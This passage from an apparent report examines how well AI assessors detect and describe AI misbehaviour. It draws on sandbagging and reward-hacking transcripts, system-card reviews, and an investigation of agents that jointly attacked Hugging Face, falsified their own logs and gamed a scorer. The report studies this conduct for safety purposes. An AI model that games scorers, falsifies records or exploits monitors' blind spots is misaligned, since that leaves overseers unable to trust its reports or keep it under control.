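| Always the most common answer | 65% | 54% | 48% | 51% |
| The model with the researchers' new add-on | 73% | 61% | 56% | 52% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the models did worse than chance when the researchers simply asked them. The add-on helped a lot, but in new categories Gemma with the add-on was only about one percentage point more accurate than always giving the same answer.

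The models also wrote free-form reports about their changes. For each model and category, another model compared the old and new answers and wrote ten reference reports of 200 to 300 words. GPT-5.6 Luna then scored each self-report against the references for coverage and precision. Models with an add-on scored higher than those without one in all six comparisons.

However, this precision score measures how well the references support a self-report, not whether the report is true. The score falls when a model correctly mentions a change that all ten references overlook, and rises when the model repeats a mistake that most of them make. The ten references all came from the same instructions, so they could easily share mistakes. Yoshida and colleagues kept the underlying answers, so a person could check a sample of the self-reports against them.

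### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Training a model on one narrow behavior leaves traces in its internal activity, and an assessor with the right tools can detect these traces instead of the behavior itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes checking how natural a target's internal activity looks before using it in tests. It also cites evidence that results from such targets depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. In AuditBench, the plain-text tool worked best on targets that had learned their behavior from documents, which are also plain text.

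Planted faults can also be unusually hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their targets not to confess, whereas many natural faults, such as careless progress reports, are easy to see. A detection rate from planted faults could therefore overstate or understate how often the faults a developer faces would be found. The gap between 51% and 22% within a single benchmark suggests the error could be large.

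This matters less when a developer is choosing between two assessors, because both can work on the same targets. Even then, which assessor does better may depend on how the researchers built the targets. Some of AuditBench's tools helped on the easiest targets but made Haiku perform worse on the hardest.

When testing profiles, it helps to include models with naturally occurring faults and comparison models without those faults. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes both. The researchers briefly train between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behavior. The behavior then appears more strongly in models that already had a hidden tendency toward it, which distinguishes them from models that did not. The researchers also apply the method to naturally occurring hidden behaviors in publicly available models.

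### Transcripts that people have labeled

METR (2025) built a test from transcripts instead of models. Its dataset, MALT, contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless runs and 1,676 with behavior that could distort an evaluation. The main examples are sandbagging and reward hacking (getting credit for a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work).

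Most of the bad behavior in MALT is artificial. METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking but no severe natural cases of sandbagging. To get examples, it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back, then had another model remove any mention of the instructions from Sonnet's reasoning. Such runs make up 1,505 of the 1,676 examples of bad behavior. METR warns that these runs are often obvious and that a model could sandbag much more subtly.

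Assessor models read these transcripts, scored each from 0 to 10 and explained the score. A lower threshold for raising an alarm catches more bad behavior but also flags more harmless runs. METR judged that its staff could cope with false alarms on 5% of harmless runs. At the threshold that produced this rate, the best assessors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, detection of sandbagging got clearly worse, but detection of reward hacking hardly changed.

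The written reasons could be completely wrong. In one run, METR asked an agent to speed up some code, and the agent tampered with the clock to make the elapsed time look a thousand times shorter. The assessor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment".

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with newer assessors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They used nearly the same prompt as METR to keep the results comparable. With the false alarm rate again at 5%, the best assessors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Sandbagging detection had barely improved in a year. The gain on reward hacking may be real, but METR had published most of MALT a year earlier, so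 some of the newer models may have seen it in training. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the task.

### Why most alarms can be false

When sandbagging is rare, most of an assessor's alarms can be false even if it catches most sandbagging and flags few other transcripts. Suppose an assessor catches 80% of sandbagging and wrongly flags 5% of transcripts without it. If it reads 10,000 transcripts and the target sandbagged in 1% of them, it catches 80 of the 100 cases and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct.

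A rate near 1% is realistic. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked rewards in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, though METR may have missed some cases. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on another set, or about 30%. The table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to three frequencies of misbehavior.

| Transcripts with misbehavior | True alarms in 10,000 | False alarms in 10,000 | Share of alarms that are true |
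| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |

If the true rate of sandbagging is 1% and checking an alarm takes ten minutes, an engineer spends about 96 hours on 575 alarms and finds 80 real cases. That may be well worth her time. But if the assessor uses the unchecked alarms to write in a profile that the target sandbagged in "about 6% of sessions", the profile overstates the rate almost sixfold.

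A second assessor could recheck the alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would keep 64 of the 80 true alarms and only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 72% of the remaining alarms would be true. But the two assessors together would miss 36 of the 100 bad transcripts. If they made similar mistakes, the second would remove fewer false alarms.

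Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are poorly suited to work where someone has to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common a behavior is. The estimate needs a correction for the assessor's errors:

true rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the 1% example, this gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If someone had measured that rate on 1,014 harmless transcripts, as many as people reviewed for MALT, the 95% interval around 5% would run from about 3.7% to 6.3%. The behavior's true rate could then be anything from zero to about 2.7%. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds better for common behaviors than for rare ones. For a rare behavior, a developer would need many more labeled harmless transcripts or have to check the alarms by hand.

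### A full prediction test

A developer can test an assessor with planted faults or labeled transcripts. To test a particular profile, the developer has to find out whether it helps people predict the AI system's behavior.

1. The developer fixes the text of the profile and the version of the target, and writes down in advance how it will score the forecasts and what result would count as success.
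2. Someone who hasn't read the profile draws new scenarios from the kind of use that the decision concerns. They should resemble real sessions as closely as possible. In earlier research that *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* cites, models judged 95% of Petri audits less realistic than the real sessions paired with them.
3. The developer divides readers into groups at random. One group gets only the target's simple scores and the average behavior of other models in similar situations. Another gets the same figures and the profile. A further group gets the figures and a different model's profile, which shows whether any fluent account would have helped as much.
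4. Each reader forecasts how likely the behavior is in each scenario.
5. The target runs the scenarios. People or logs establish what happened, because the assessor that wrote the profile might repeat its mistakes.

The readers can be people or models. A model may have learned about the target from its training data, so the developer should remove the target's name from everything the model reads.

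The running example shows how many sessions such a test needs. Its profile gives a misreport rate of 12.5% when tests are slow and 0.4% otherwise, while its simple score gives an overall rate of 2%. Suppose half of the new sessions have slow tests, and the target now misreports in 10% of those and 1% of the others. The Brier score is a suitable measure. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a misreport as 1 and an honest report as 0, so a lower score is better.

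| Forecaster | Forecast for slow tests | Forecast for other sessions | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the true rates | 10% | 1% | 0.0500 |
| Has the profile | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0503 |
| Has only the overall score | 2% | 2% | 0.0532 |

The profile removes about 90% of the error that a reader could avoid. But most of each score comes from chance, because nobody can tell which session will contain a misreport. The developer would need about 1,800 new sessions for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the profile and the overall score. A developer can realistically run that many, although a medical school could not.

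If readers with the profile forecast no better than readers with only the scores, the profile may be false, it may be true but add nothing to the scores, or readers may have misunderstood it. If readers make very different forecasts from the same text, the wording is probably unclear. If their forecasts agree but are wrong, the developer should check the claims.

### Checking again after release

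New test scenarios still differ from real use, so the developer should repeat the comparison once people are using the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made this comparison for numerical forecasts at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies. The researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts for GPT-5.4 and finalized them before looking at the figures from real use, although their method included a change they had made after the release.

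For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But Williams and colleagues also tried a simple baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simulation beat this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but not on average. Evaluators should test a new model's profile against the same baseline, because readers may already forecast well from the old model's profile.

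The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Its simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but its rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers trace most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

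OpenAI used the same grader before and after release. This keeps the comparison fair, but the forecast can look accurate even if the grader misses many cases both times. A developer that rechecks a profile should have people who have not seen the forecasts read a random sample of the real sessions and record what happened. It should also keep the original profile available beside any corrections, so that readers can see which claims failed and judge how much to trust the same assessor's account of the next model.

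## Worked example: a model's review of a system card

The alignment chapter of the Opus 4.8 system card includes a one-paragraph verdict on the chapter itself. Claude Mythos Preview wrote the verdict shortly before publication, and Anthropic describes it as an experimental source of extra assurance that the chapter is accurate and complete. It is an unusual narrative assessment because Mythos Preview judged a document about Opus 4.8 rather than Opus 4.8's behavior.

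### The question and the answer

Mythos Preview received a near-final draft of the chapter and access to many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which contained the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment. It could also direct subagents, additional model instances that each investigate one part of a task. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with "the state of internal discussions" and judge whether the draft misrepresented anything material, left out important concerns or had other important flaws.

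Anthropic also asked for a short opinion that it could publish. The opinion could not reveal competitively sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims that Anthropic had not substantiated well enough to stand behind. The last limit could keep out useful information, such as a worry that a few employees have but nobody has checked. Outside readers have no other way to learn about such a worry.

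Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid". It found no false statements and no evidence of omissions in bad faith. It noted that the draft prominently disclosed the model's speculation about graders, which had caused the most concern inside the company. It then suggested three improvements:

- The draft concluded that this speculation had not affected outward behavior. It could acknowledge more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming (acting to earn reward).
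- Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a principled limitation, and there was reportedly evidence from its internal activity that it knew it was taking a shortcut. The draft could connect the two more explicitly.
- The draft made a claim about transcripts from late in training. The writers should confirm that someone had checked it on the released version of the model and across the relevant types of training task.

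Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable". Its printed response accepts the point about training-gaming but doesn't mention the other two suggestions. In the published chapter, the key findings still include the conclusion about outward behavior, with no caveat about the missing test. The list of feedback from early users mentions early stopping but not the evidence about shortcuts. Someone who reads only the key findings will not learn about these gaps, which are described in the verdict.

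### A reviewer that found its earlier answer

Mythos Preview had also reviewed the corresponding chapter for Opus 4.7. According to allthings.how, it pointed out that Anthropic had prepared the assessment under time pressure, that questions about evaluation awareness remained open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases.

When Anthropic asked for a review of the Opus 4.8 chapter without further instructions, Mythos Preview found information about this earlier review and produced a very similar one instead of working from scratch. Anthropic therefore added a note in which it asked the model not to read or anchor on discussion of earlier reviews, and listed places where the model might come across "spoilers". The published verdict comes from a review produced with this note in place. A review that repeated the points about Opus 4.7 could easily have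 missed the lack of a test for training-gaming.

This matters for any assessment that a developer repeats with each release. If two successive reviews raise the same concerns, the reports may share a weakness or the reviewer may have copied its earlier review. Copying also makes a weakness more likely to go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a recurring weakness in a developer's reports. Five independent reviews of successive reports would all miss it about 1% of the time. If each review after the first has a 90% chance of repeating the one before, all five will miss it about 31% of the time.

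An instruction to avoid earlier reviews helps only if the reviewer follows it, so removing those reviews from the files it can search would be safer. Later models could still have learned about the reviews in training. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Mythos 5.1, and it published the Opus 4.8 review on May 28.

Anthropic apparently has reviews of the Opus 4.8 chapter from before and after it added the note. If it published them together, readers could see which findings changed when the reviewer worked from scratch.

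### How far the verdict reaches

Kane's four inferences help to separate what this review supports from what it leaves open.

The review's score depends on whether Mythos Preview noticed the important differences between the draft and the internal discussion. Its suggestions are specific enough to show that it read both with some care. But Anthropic doesn't report which channels the model read, how many claims it checked or what its subagents found. If the draft contained 200 claims, four of them false, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would miss all four 65% of the time.

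Readers have only one published review from which to judge whether its findings generalize. Another run might have followed up different discussions and raised different points, just as the five models that audited the same benchmark tasks differed from one another. The anchoring finding is another reason to doubt that the result is stable, since changing the instructions led to a different review.

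Extrapolation is the weakest step. The review tested whether the draft matched internal discussion, but both could be wrong about the model in the same way. If Anthropic's staff believed that Opus 4.8 rarely hid mistakes, and their tests missed most of the cases where it did, the draft would still match the Slack messages.

Something similar happened with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. In its review of the chapter on that model, Mythos Preview wrote that the draft included every substantive concern it had found in the internal record. An outside partner later tested Fable 5.1 and caught it exploiting a flaw in a sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic reports that the partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident as mild, but Mythos Preview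 could not have found it by reading Slack because nobody had noticed it yet. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught this case and the more serious cybersecurity incidents.

The review is a sensible last check on a draft, since writers can still add a caveat or correct a sentence at that stage. It comes too late for most new experiments. Anthropic could agree that it needed better measurements of training-gaming, but could hardly produce them before publication. A reader can take the verdict as modest evidence that the chapter reflects what Anthropic's staff believed. The verdict adds almost nothing to the case for releasing the model, which depends on whether those beliefs were true.

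### Reviews in four later cards

Anthropic has used almost the same prompt and described the same kind of access in at least four later system cards. The reviewer changed from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 with the Opus 5 card.

| Models in the card | Reviewer | Main reservations | Anthropic's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | The chapter doesn't cover every problem fixed during development or explain decisions that led to some regressions | Broadly reasonable, but perhaps slightly too warm |
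| Sonnet 5 | Mythos Preview | The prose leaves out a pattern of "approval-shortcutting" and some regressions in narrow categories of harm | Discussed the chapter's scope with the reviewer, which then revised its review |
| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | The draft ignores how the model manages other agents and understates its overconfidence | Broadly reasonable; plans new tests of both |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | The draft leaves out some incidents and gaps in testing | Agrees with the broad conclusions and explains the omissions |

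In its review of the Mythos 5 chapter, Mythos Preview made the obvious mistake of writing about "my alignment properties", although the chapter was about a different model. Anthropic pointed this out in print, and also thought the review was perhaps warmer than the reviewer's own list of candidate concerns justified. Anthropic did not publish that list, so outsiders can't tell how much Mythos Preview softened its findings for the public version.

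The Sonnet 5 review changed after a brief conversation with someone at Anthropic about what the chapter was meant to cover. Anthropic discloses that Mythos Preview had originally also criticized the chapter for not mentioning two regressions on guidelines for messages to suicidal users, and for saying too little about the model leaking confidential information unprompted. Anthropic usually treats the first subject as outside this chapter. On the second, Mythos Preview looked further and decided that such leaks had not increased overall. Dropping both points may have been justified, but the company under review had helped to settle what the reviewer would criticize. The final version also mentions that the chapter didn't say most of the behaviors flagged in the audit had required adversarial prompting, a caveat that would have made Sonnet 5 look better.

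The evidence that a review changed the published text is strongest for Opus 5. Mythos 5 reported that the model could pass on claims from subagents to users without verifying them, and it recommended acknowledging that the audit barely covered such settings. It also wrote that the draft understated internal measurements of the model making confident claims and later retracting them. The review ends with "We made revisions in response to this review." However, Anthropic presents that sentence as part of Mythos 5's suggested report and doesn't list the revisions. The published section on early use describes overconfident claims followed by "theatrical retractions", but gives no figures for them. Without the draft, readers can't tell whether the description was there before the review.

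The Fable 5.1 card contains a clearer sign of influence. In the chapter's introduction, Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has relatively thin coverage of scenarios with several agents, which is close to what Mythos 5 had recommended for Opus 5. However, Anthropic attributes its greater interest in blind spots to the incidents that outsiders caught, so the review may not have been the cause.

For Fable 5.1, Mythos 5 also spot-checked some figures against the underlying data, which is better evidence than a match with what staff said about them. Its criticisms were about omissions from the draft. The card gave only aggregate coverage to two observations that Anthropic had internally grouped with the sandbox incident. Anthropic replied that it needed third-party approval to describe them and considered both less concerning. Mythos 5 also wrote that the list of blind spots should include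 thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic answered that no feasible number of test sessions could characterize behaviors that rare, and that this was an inherent limitation rather than a temporary blind spot. That explains the gap, but it seems to be more a reason for listing it than for omitting it.

### The reviewer's ties and the case for publishing

Outside readers have objected to Claude models assessing one another. That objection is stronger here because each reviewer had also worked on the audit that the chapter reports. Mythos Preview was an investigator for Opus 4.8 and the judge for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 was the judge for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If a judge misses a fault in the transcripts, staff may discuss its clean results on Slack, and the same model, as reviewer, may then confirm that the draft reports those results faithfully.

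The objection matters less for the narrow question Anthropic asked. A reviewer needs no special insight into the target to notice that a measurement appears in Slack but not in the draft. The shared origin matters more when the reviewer has to decide which missing concerns are important.

There is also a good case for the practice. Readers probably would not have known about the two other incidents with Fable 5.1 or the internal measurements of Opus 5's overconfidence without these reviews. Anthropic published its main prompt, criticism that it did not fully act on, and embarrassing details about the reviewer. No outside critic has comparable access to the internal discussion. If the reviews become customary, a developer that drops one can expect to be asked why.

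Outside readers can notice problems that a reviewer with inside access may miss. cheema found that confusing wording and incomplete results in the Mythos 5.2 card made it surprisingly unclear how common evaluation awareness was in the audit. A reviewer that has read the internal discussion may know what a sentence is supposed to mean and not notice that others can't tell. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is also based on published documents. It compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess transparency and verifiability.

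### Testing the reviewer

All five reviews were favorable, and none reported a material misrepresentation. We would expect this result if all five drafts were honest, but also if the reviewer approves almost any competent draft. Testing the reviewer on drafts with planted omissions could distinguish these possibilities.

Anthropic could delete the passage about a known concern from a draft, leave the internal discussion in place and see whether the reviewer reports the gap. If the reviewer caught ten out of ten such omissions, it would probably catch at least 74% of omissions of that kind (the lower limit at 95% confidence). The reviewer should also see unaltered drafts, since one that reported gaps in every draft would catch all ten. In some drafts, Anthropic could soften a passage instead of deleting it, because a chapter that mentions every concern may still mislead by playing down the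 worst. Staff would have to avoid discussing the test in channels that the reviewer reads.

Several reviews would also help if no reviewer could see the others' work. If each independently had a 50% chance of noticing an omission, at least one of four reviewers would notice it 94% of the time. Anthropic could also have another developer's model review the draft, giving it a confidential file of the main internal findings instead of access to Slack. That model would then depend on whoever compiled the file.

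The easiest improvement would be to publish each reviewer's full list of concerns, with redactions marked, beside its short verdict. Such a list already exists for Mythos 5, and publishing it would let readers judge whether the review was too favorable.

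## Worked example: an incident investigation that relied on AI analysts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved and why.

The AI analysts in this investigation had only raw records, and OpenAI's understanding of the incident was still changing while they worked. Their job was therefore much closer to writing a profile from transcripts than to reviewing Anthropic's system card, where the model had a finished draft to compare with staff discussions.

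### How the investigators covered the material

Wijk and colleagues (two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, how they collaborated and whether they hid anything. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI.

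GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. Copies of Sol worked as analysts and often directed further copies. The main tool was a search for one behavior at a time, which the investigators called a sweep:

1. The investigators choose a behavior, such as attempts to deceive people.
2. Sol reads every transcript in sections and lists the entries that best show the behavior. It explains each entry and rates its importance from 1 to 5.
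3. An analyst reads the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, searches some of the transcripts, and writes up how common and how serious the behavior was.
4. The investigators read what the analyst wrote and open some of the passages it cites.

If Sol overlooks an entry in step 2, nobody is likely to see it in step 4. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to use much of the final analysis from three of them.

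### Errors that people caught

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. He says the AI analysts' outputs were often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details.

Wijk and colleagues report that one AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. When the investigators asked an analyst to look for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up.

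The material was hard for people to interpret too. For a long time the investigators thought that a word in many messages referred to a project phase. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organized much of the other agents' work.

Wijk and colleagues judge that their AI analysts were significantly less reliable than human researchers and had worse judgment. They believe a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described AI agents as weaker at strategic judgment and at modeling adversaries, both of which are needed to investigate a hacking incident. But without AI analysts, the investigation would have been far smaller.

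### Analysts that adopted the agents' viewpoint

Sol also tended to accept the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocent description. The analyst's write-up did not clearly describe the agent's actions as malicious and deceptive.

The investigators asked another analyst to review the episode. The analyst replied that the original write-up may have overstated the concern, since the agent had approval from the message board and may have believed the code's owner also approved. The board consisted of other agents, many of which were taking part in the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares this reasoning to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers approved the job.

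The original write-up was too mild, and a review by the same model made it milder still. Someone who saw only the two analysts' opinions might have settled on a point between them, although the truth lay outside that range.

Wijk and colleagues don't establish why Sol did this. One plausible cause is that transcripts with written reasoning contain the agent's justification for nearly every step but seldom contain anyone else's objections. Another is that Sol was analyzing some copies of itself, which made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. AI analysts from another developer, reading the same transcripts with and without the reasoning, could have helped separate these causes.

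The investigators worry that their analysts may have been too charitable about deception and may have made the agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. Too much charity could fully explain a report of little deception, but it gives no reason to doubt a report that the agents knew they were breaking the rules.

### What a fuller dataset changed

The investigators planned a single visit. OpenAI invited them back twice, and each time the account changed substantially.

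| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | What the investigators understood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Part of it, then a full copy late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Full copy | How agents reasoned about ethics and what types of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Full copy | The main projects, who organized them, and that agents had altered some records |

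OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board during their second visit and had an analyst look for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analyst could trace only three of those. The sample is tiny, and the 95% interval for the share traced runs from about 4% to 48%, but even at the upper end most of the attack was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%.

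OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set. In a new random sample of 100 messages, an analyst found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. If all 99 matches are right, the 95% interval starts at 94.6%, so "well over" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. The transcripts themselves cover a bit over 90% of the activity, because many have small gaps or end early.

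According to Greenblatt, the investigators learned of the altered records, the organizing agent's story and the broad structure of the agents' projects only during the third visit. They reached a decent understanding of much of this on the visit's final day. They had warned in the draft they submitted on August 7 that it could be missing important events, but if OpenAI had published that draft, readers would still have received a seriously incomplete account.

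The change was only partly due to more data. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the altered records. The investigators found them by following up on that sweep's results, then added a sweep specifically for tampering. A sweep can miss whatever its instructions don't describe well, even if the evidence is in the transcripts it covers.

### When agents alter the evidence

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain passages where an agent falsified the record of its own actions. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, explains that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but their methods affected the same records that people would read. All the falsified passages the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize.

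The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the sweep that produced it missed several cases the investigators knew about from other work. If the sweep caught two thirds of the altered transcripts, the real number would be 144, or 11%.

Altered records undermine the usual check on a narrative assessment, which is to open the cited transcript. A log is good evidence only if the target can't write to it. Here, an analyst could accurately quote and cite a falsified passage, and a person who followed the citation would confirm something that never happened.

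Checking such a passage requires a record that the agent could not change. Other agents' transcripts, the message board and the attacked company's logs all help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company also analyzed with language models. Wijk and colleagues relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details.

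The message board was not fully protected from tampering either. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, but agents had gained more access to OpenAI's systems by the time the company copied the board.

The investigators think it unlikely that larger falsifications went unnoticed, because they would expect to see some cases between the crude tests they found and a forgery that left no trace. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on Sol detecting the intermediate cases, and Sol had missed some of the simple ones.

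### What human checks could reach

The investigators tried to check the most important claims by hand. They also told the analysts to set out their arguments, with evidence, clearly enough for a person to judge. A reader can then spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the quoted passages, but can't detect selective quotation, since the analyst chooses the passages.

Wijk and colleagues also read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. Analysts had picked most of the transcript passages, but the investigators chose some at random.

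The amount of text severely limited such checks. Albergotti estimates that the transcripts were about as long as 10,000 novels. If each of the three investigators had read a novel's worth every day and done nothing else, together they would have covered 18 novels' worth, or about 0.2% of the text. Even the analysts' reports came to well over a thousand pages, more than 55 pages per investigator per day. Greenblatt points out that a single analyst couldn't take in the whole record either, because only a tiny fraction of it fits into a model's input.

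The investigators don't report how many of the analysts' claims they checked or how many were wrong. Their examples show that errors occurred, but readers can't use them to estimate how many remain. Even a small random audit of the claims would have been more informative than a general warning that other errors are likely.

Some narrower checks did produce an error rate. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from the moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They then hid known times one by one and estimated them again. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up 20 exact times, which agreed well with the estimates. Known times tend to cluster, so hiding them is a weaker test of the estimates in stretches without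 any.

When a measurement was poor, the investigators sometimes made the claim less specific. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages into 56 types of work, which the investigators grouped into broader categories. The model often confused attempts to tamper with transcripts with attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two. Readers lose that distinction, but charting it would have implied more precision than the model's labels had.

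The investigators couldn't trace a few anecdotes to their sources because they wrote them up after leaving OpenAI. In one case they no longer knew which agent had written a quoted passage. In another they couldn't confirm that an agent had done what it seemed to have decided to do. They disclose both problems in their notes, but they would have avoided the first if an analyst had recorded the transcript and position of every quotation.

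### Judging the account by Kane's inferences

The scoring inference is strong for simple facts that a script can count or a person can look up, such as the number of messages. It is much weaker for summaries of long episodes, many of which nobody could verify in full.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that Sol may have lied to them or misled them on purpose. They noticed no specific lie, but are not confident they would have detected one. They also suggest that reading about agents that helped each other could have made collusion more salient to Sol. Greenblatt says they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. That makes deception less likely, but none of their checks would reliably have caught an analyst that left out the worst cases without saying so. The detection rates that Hall and Thompson measured on labeled transcripts don't settle this, because Sol wasn't among the newer models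 they tested.

The findings generalized much better on the third visit, when the sample included nearly every agent that had used the board. Some conclusions still rest on smaller samples. For example, the finding that agents often knew their behavior was unintended comes from sweeps of 10 to 30 transcripts on the first visit. Those sweeps are enough to show that many agents said so in their reasoning, but not to estimate what share of the 700 attackers did.

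The investigation offers little basis for generalizing beyond the incident, and its report makes few broader claims. The agreed scope excluded whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The conditions were also unusual, so the incident doesn't show how these models would treat an ordinary user's request. An estimated 30–40% of the evaluation's targets were impossible to attack in the intended way, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards.

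Whether the account is good enough therefore depends on the decision it is used for. It gives OpenAI ample reason to isolate its agents better and monitor how they communicate, since even a few confirmed cases would justify that. It can't support a judgment that OpenAI's repairs are adequate, which was also outside the investigation's scope. Cotra goes much further in a personal essay, writing that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The investigation documents the scale and cooperation that worry her, but the rest of her forecast depends on how future agents will behave, which it did not study.

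OpenAI also influenced the text. It could redact any non-public information, and its feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgment calls. They stand by their conclusions and say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. However, OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had over 100. The others appear as paraphrases, so outsiders can't check the original wording.

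### Events and motives

The account is most convincing about events, because they leave traces in several places. In its technical report, OpenAI also dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13. The two accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI supplied the investigators' data and used their findings in its analysis. But Hugging Face had its own records and had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to the evaluation.

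Even the accounts of events differ in places. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI reports 14. They may have counted different things, and anyone with the underlying records could resolve the discrepancy.

The agents' motives are harder to determine, even with the same records. Cotra initially assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. The investigation concluded that most wanted information about the automated scorer so they could fool it. Part of the evidence comes from the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An analyst tagged every motive it found in each agent's reasoning. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in task solutions or other agents' records in 89.

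With so much overlap, the conclusion depends on which motive the analyst considered primary. The analyst chose the scorer for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. If the true split was 45% each, and the analyst misclassified a third of the agents looking for solutions or records as interested in the scorer, it would have reported the same 60% and 30%.

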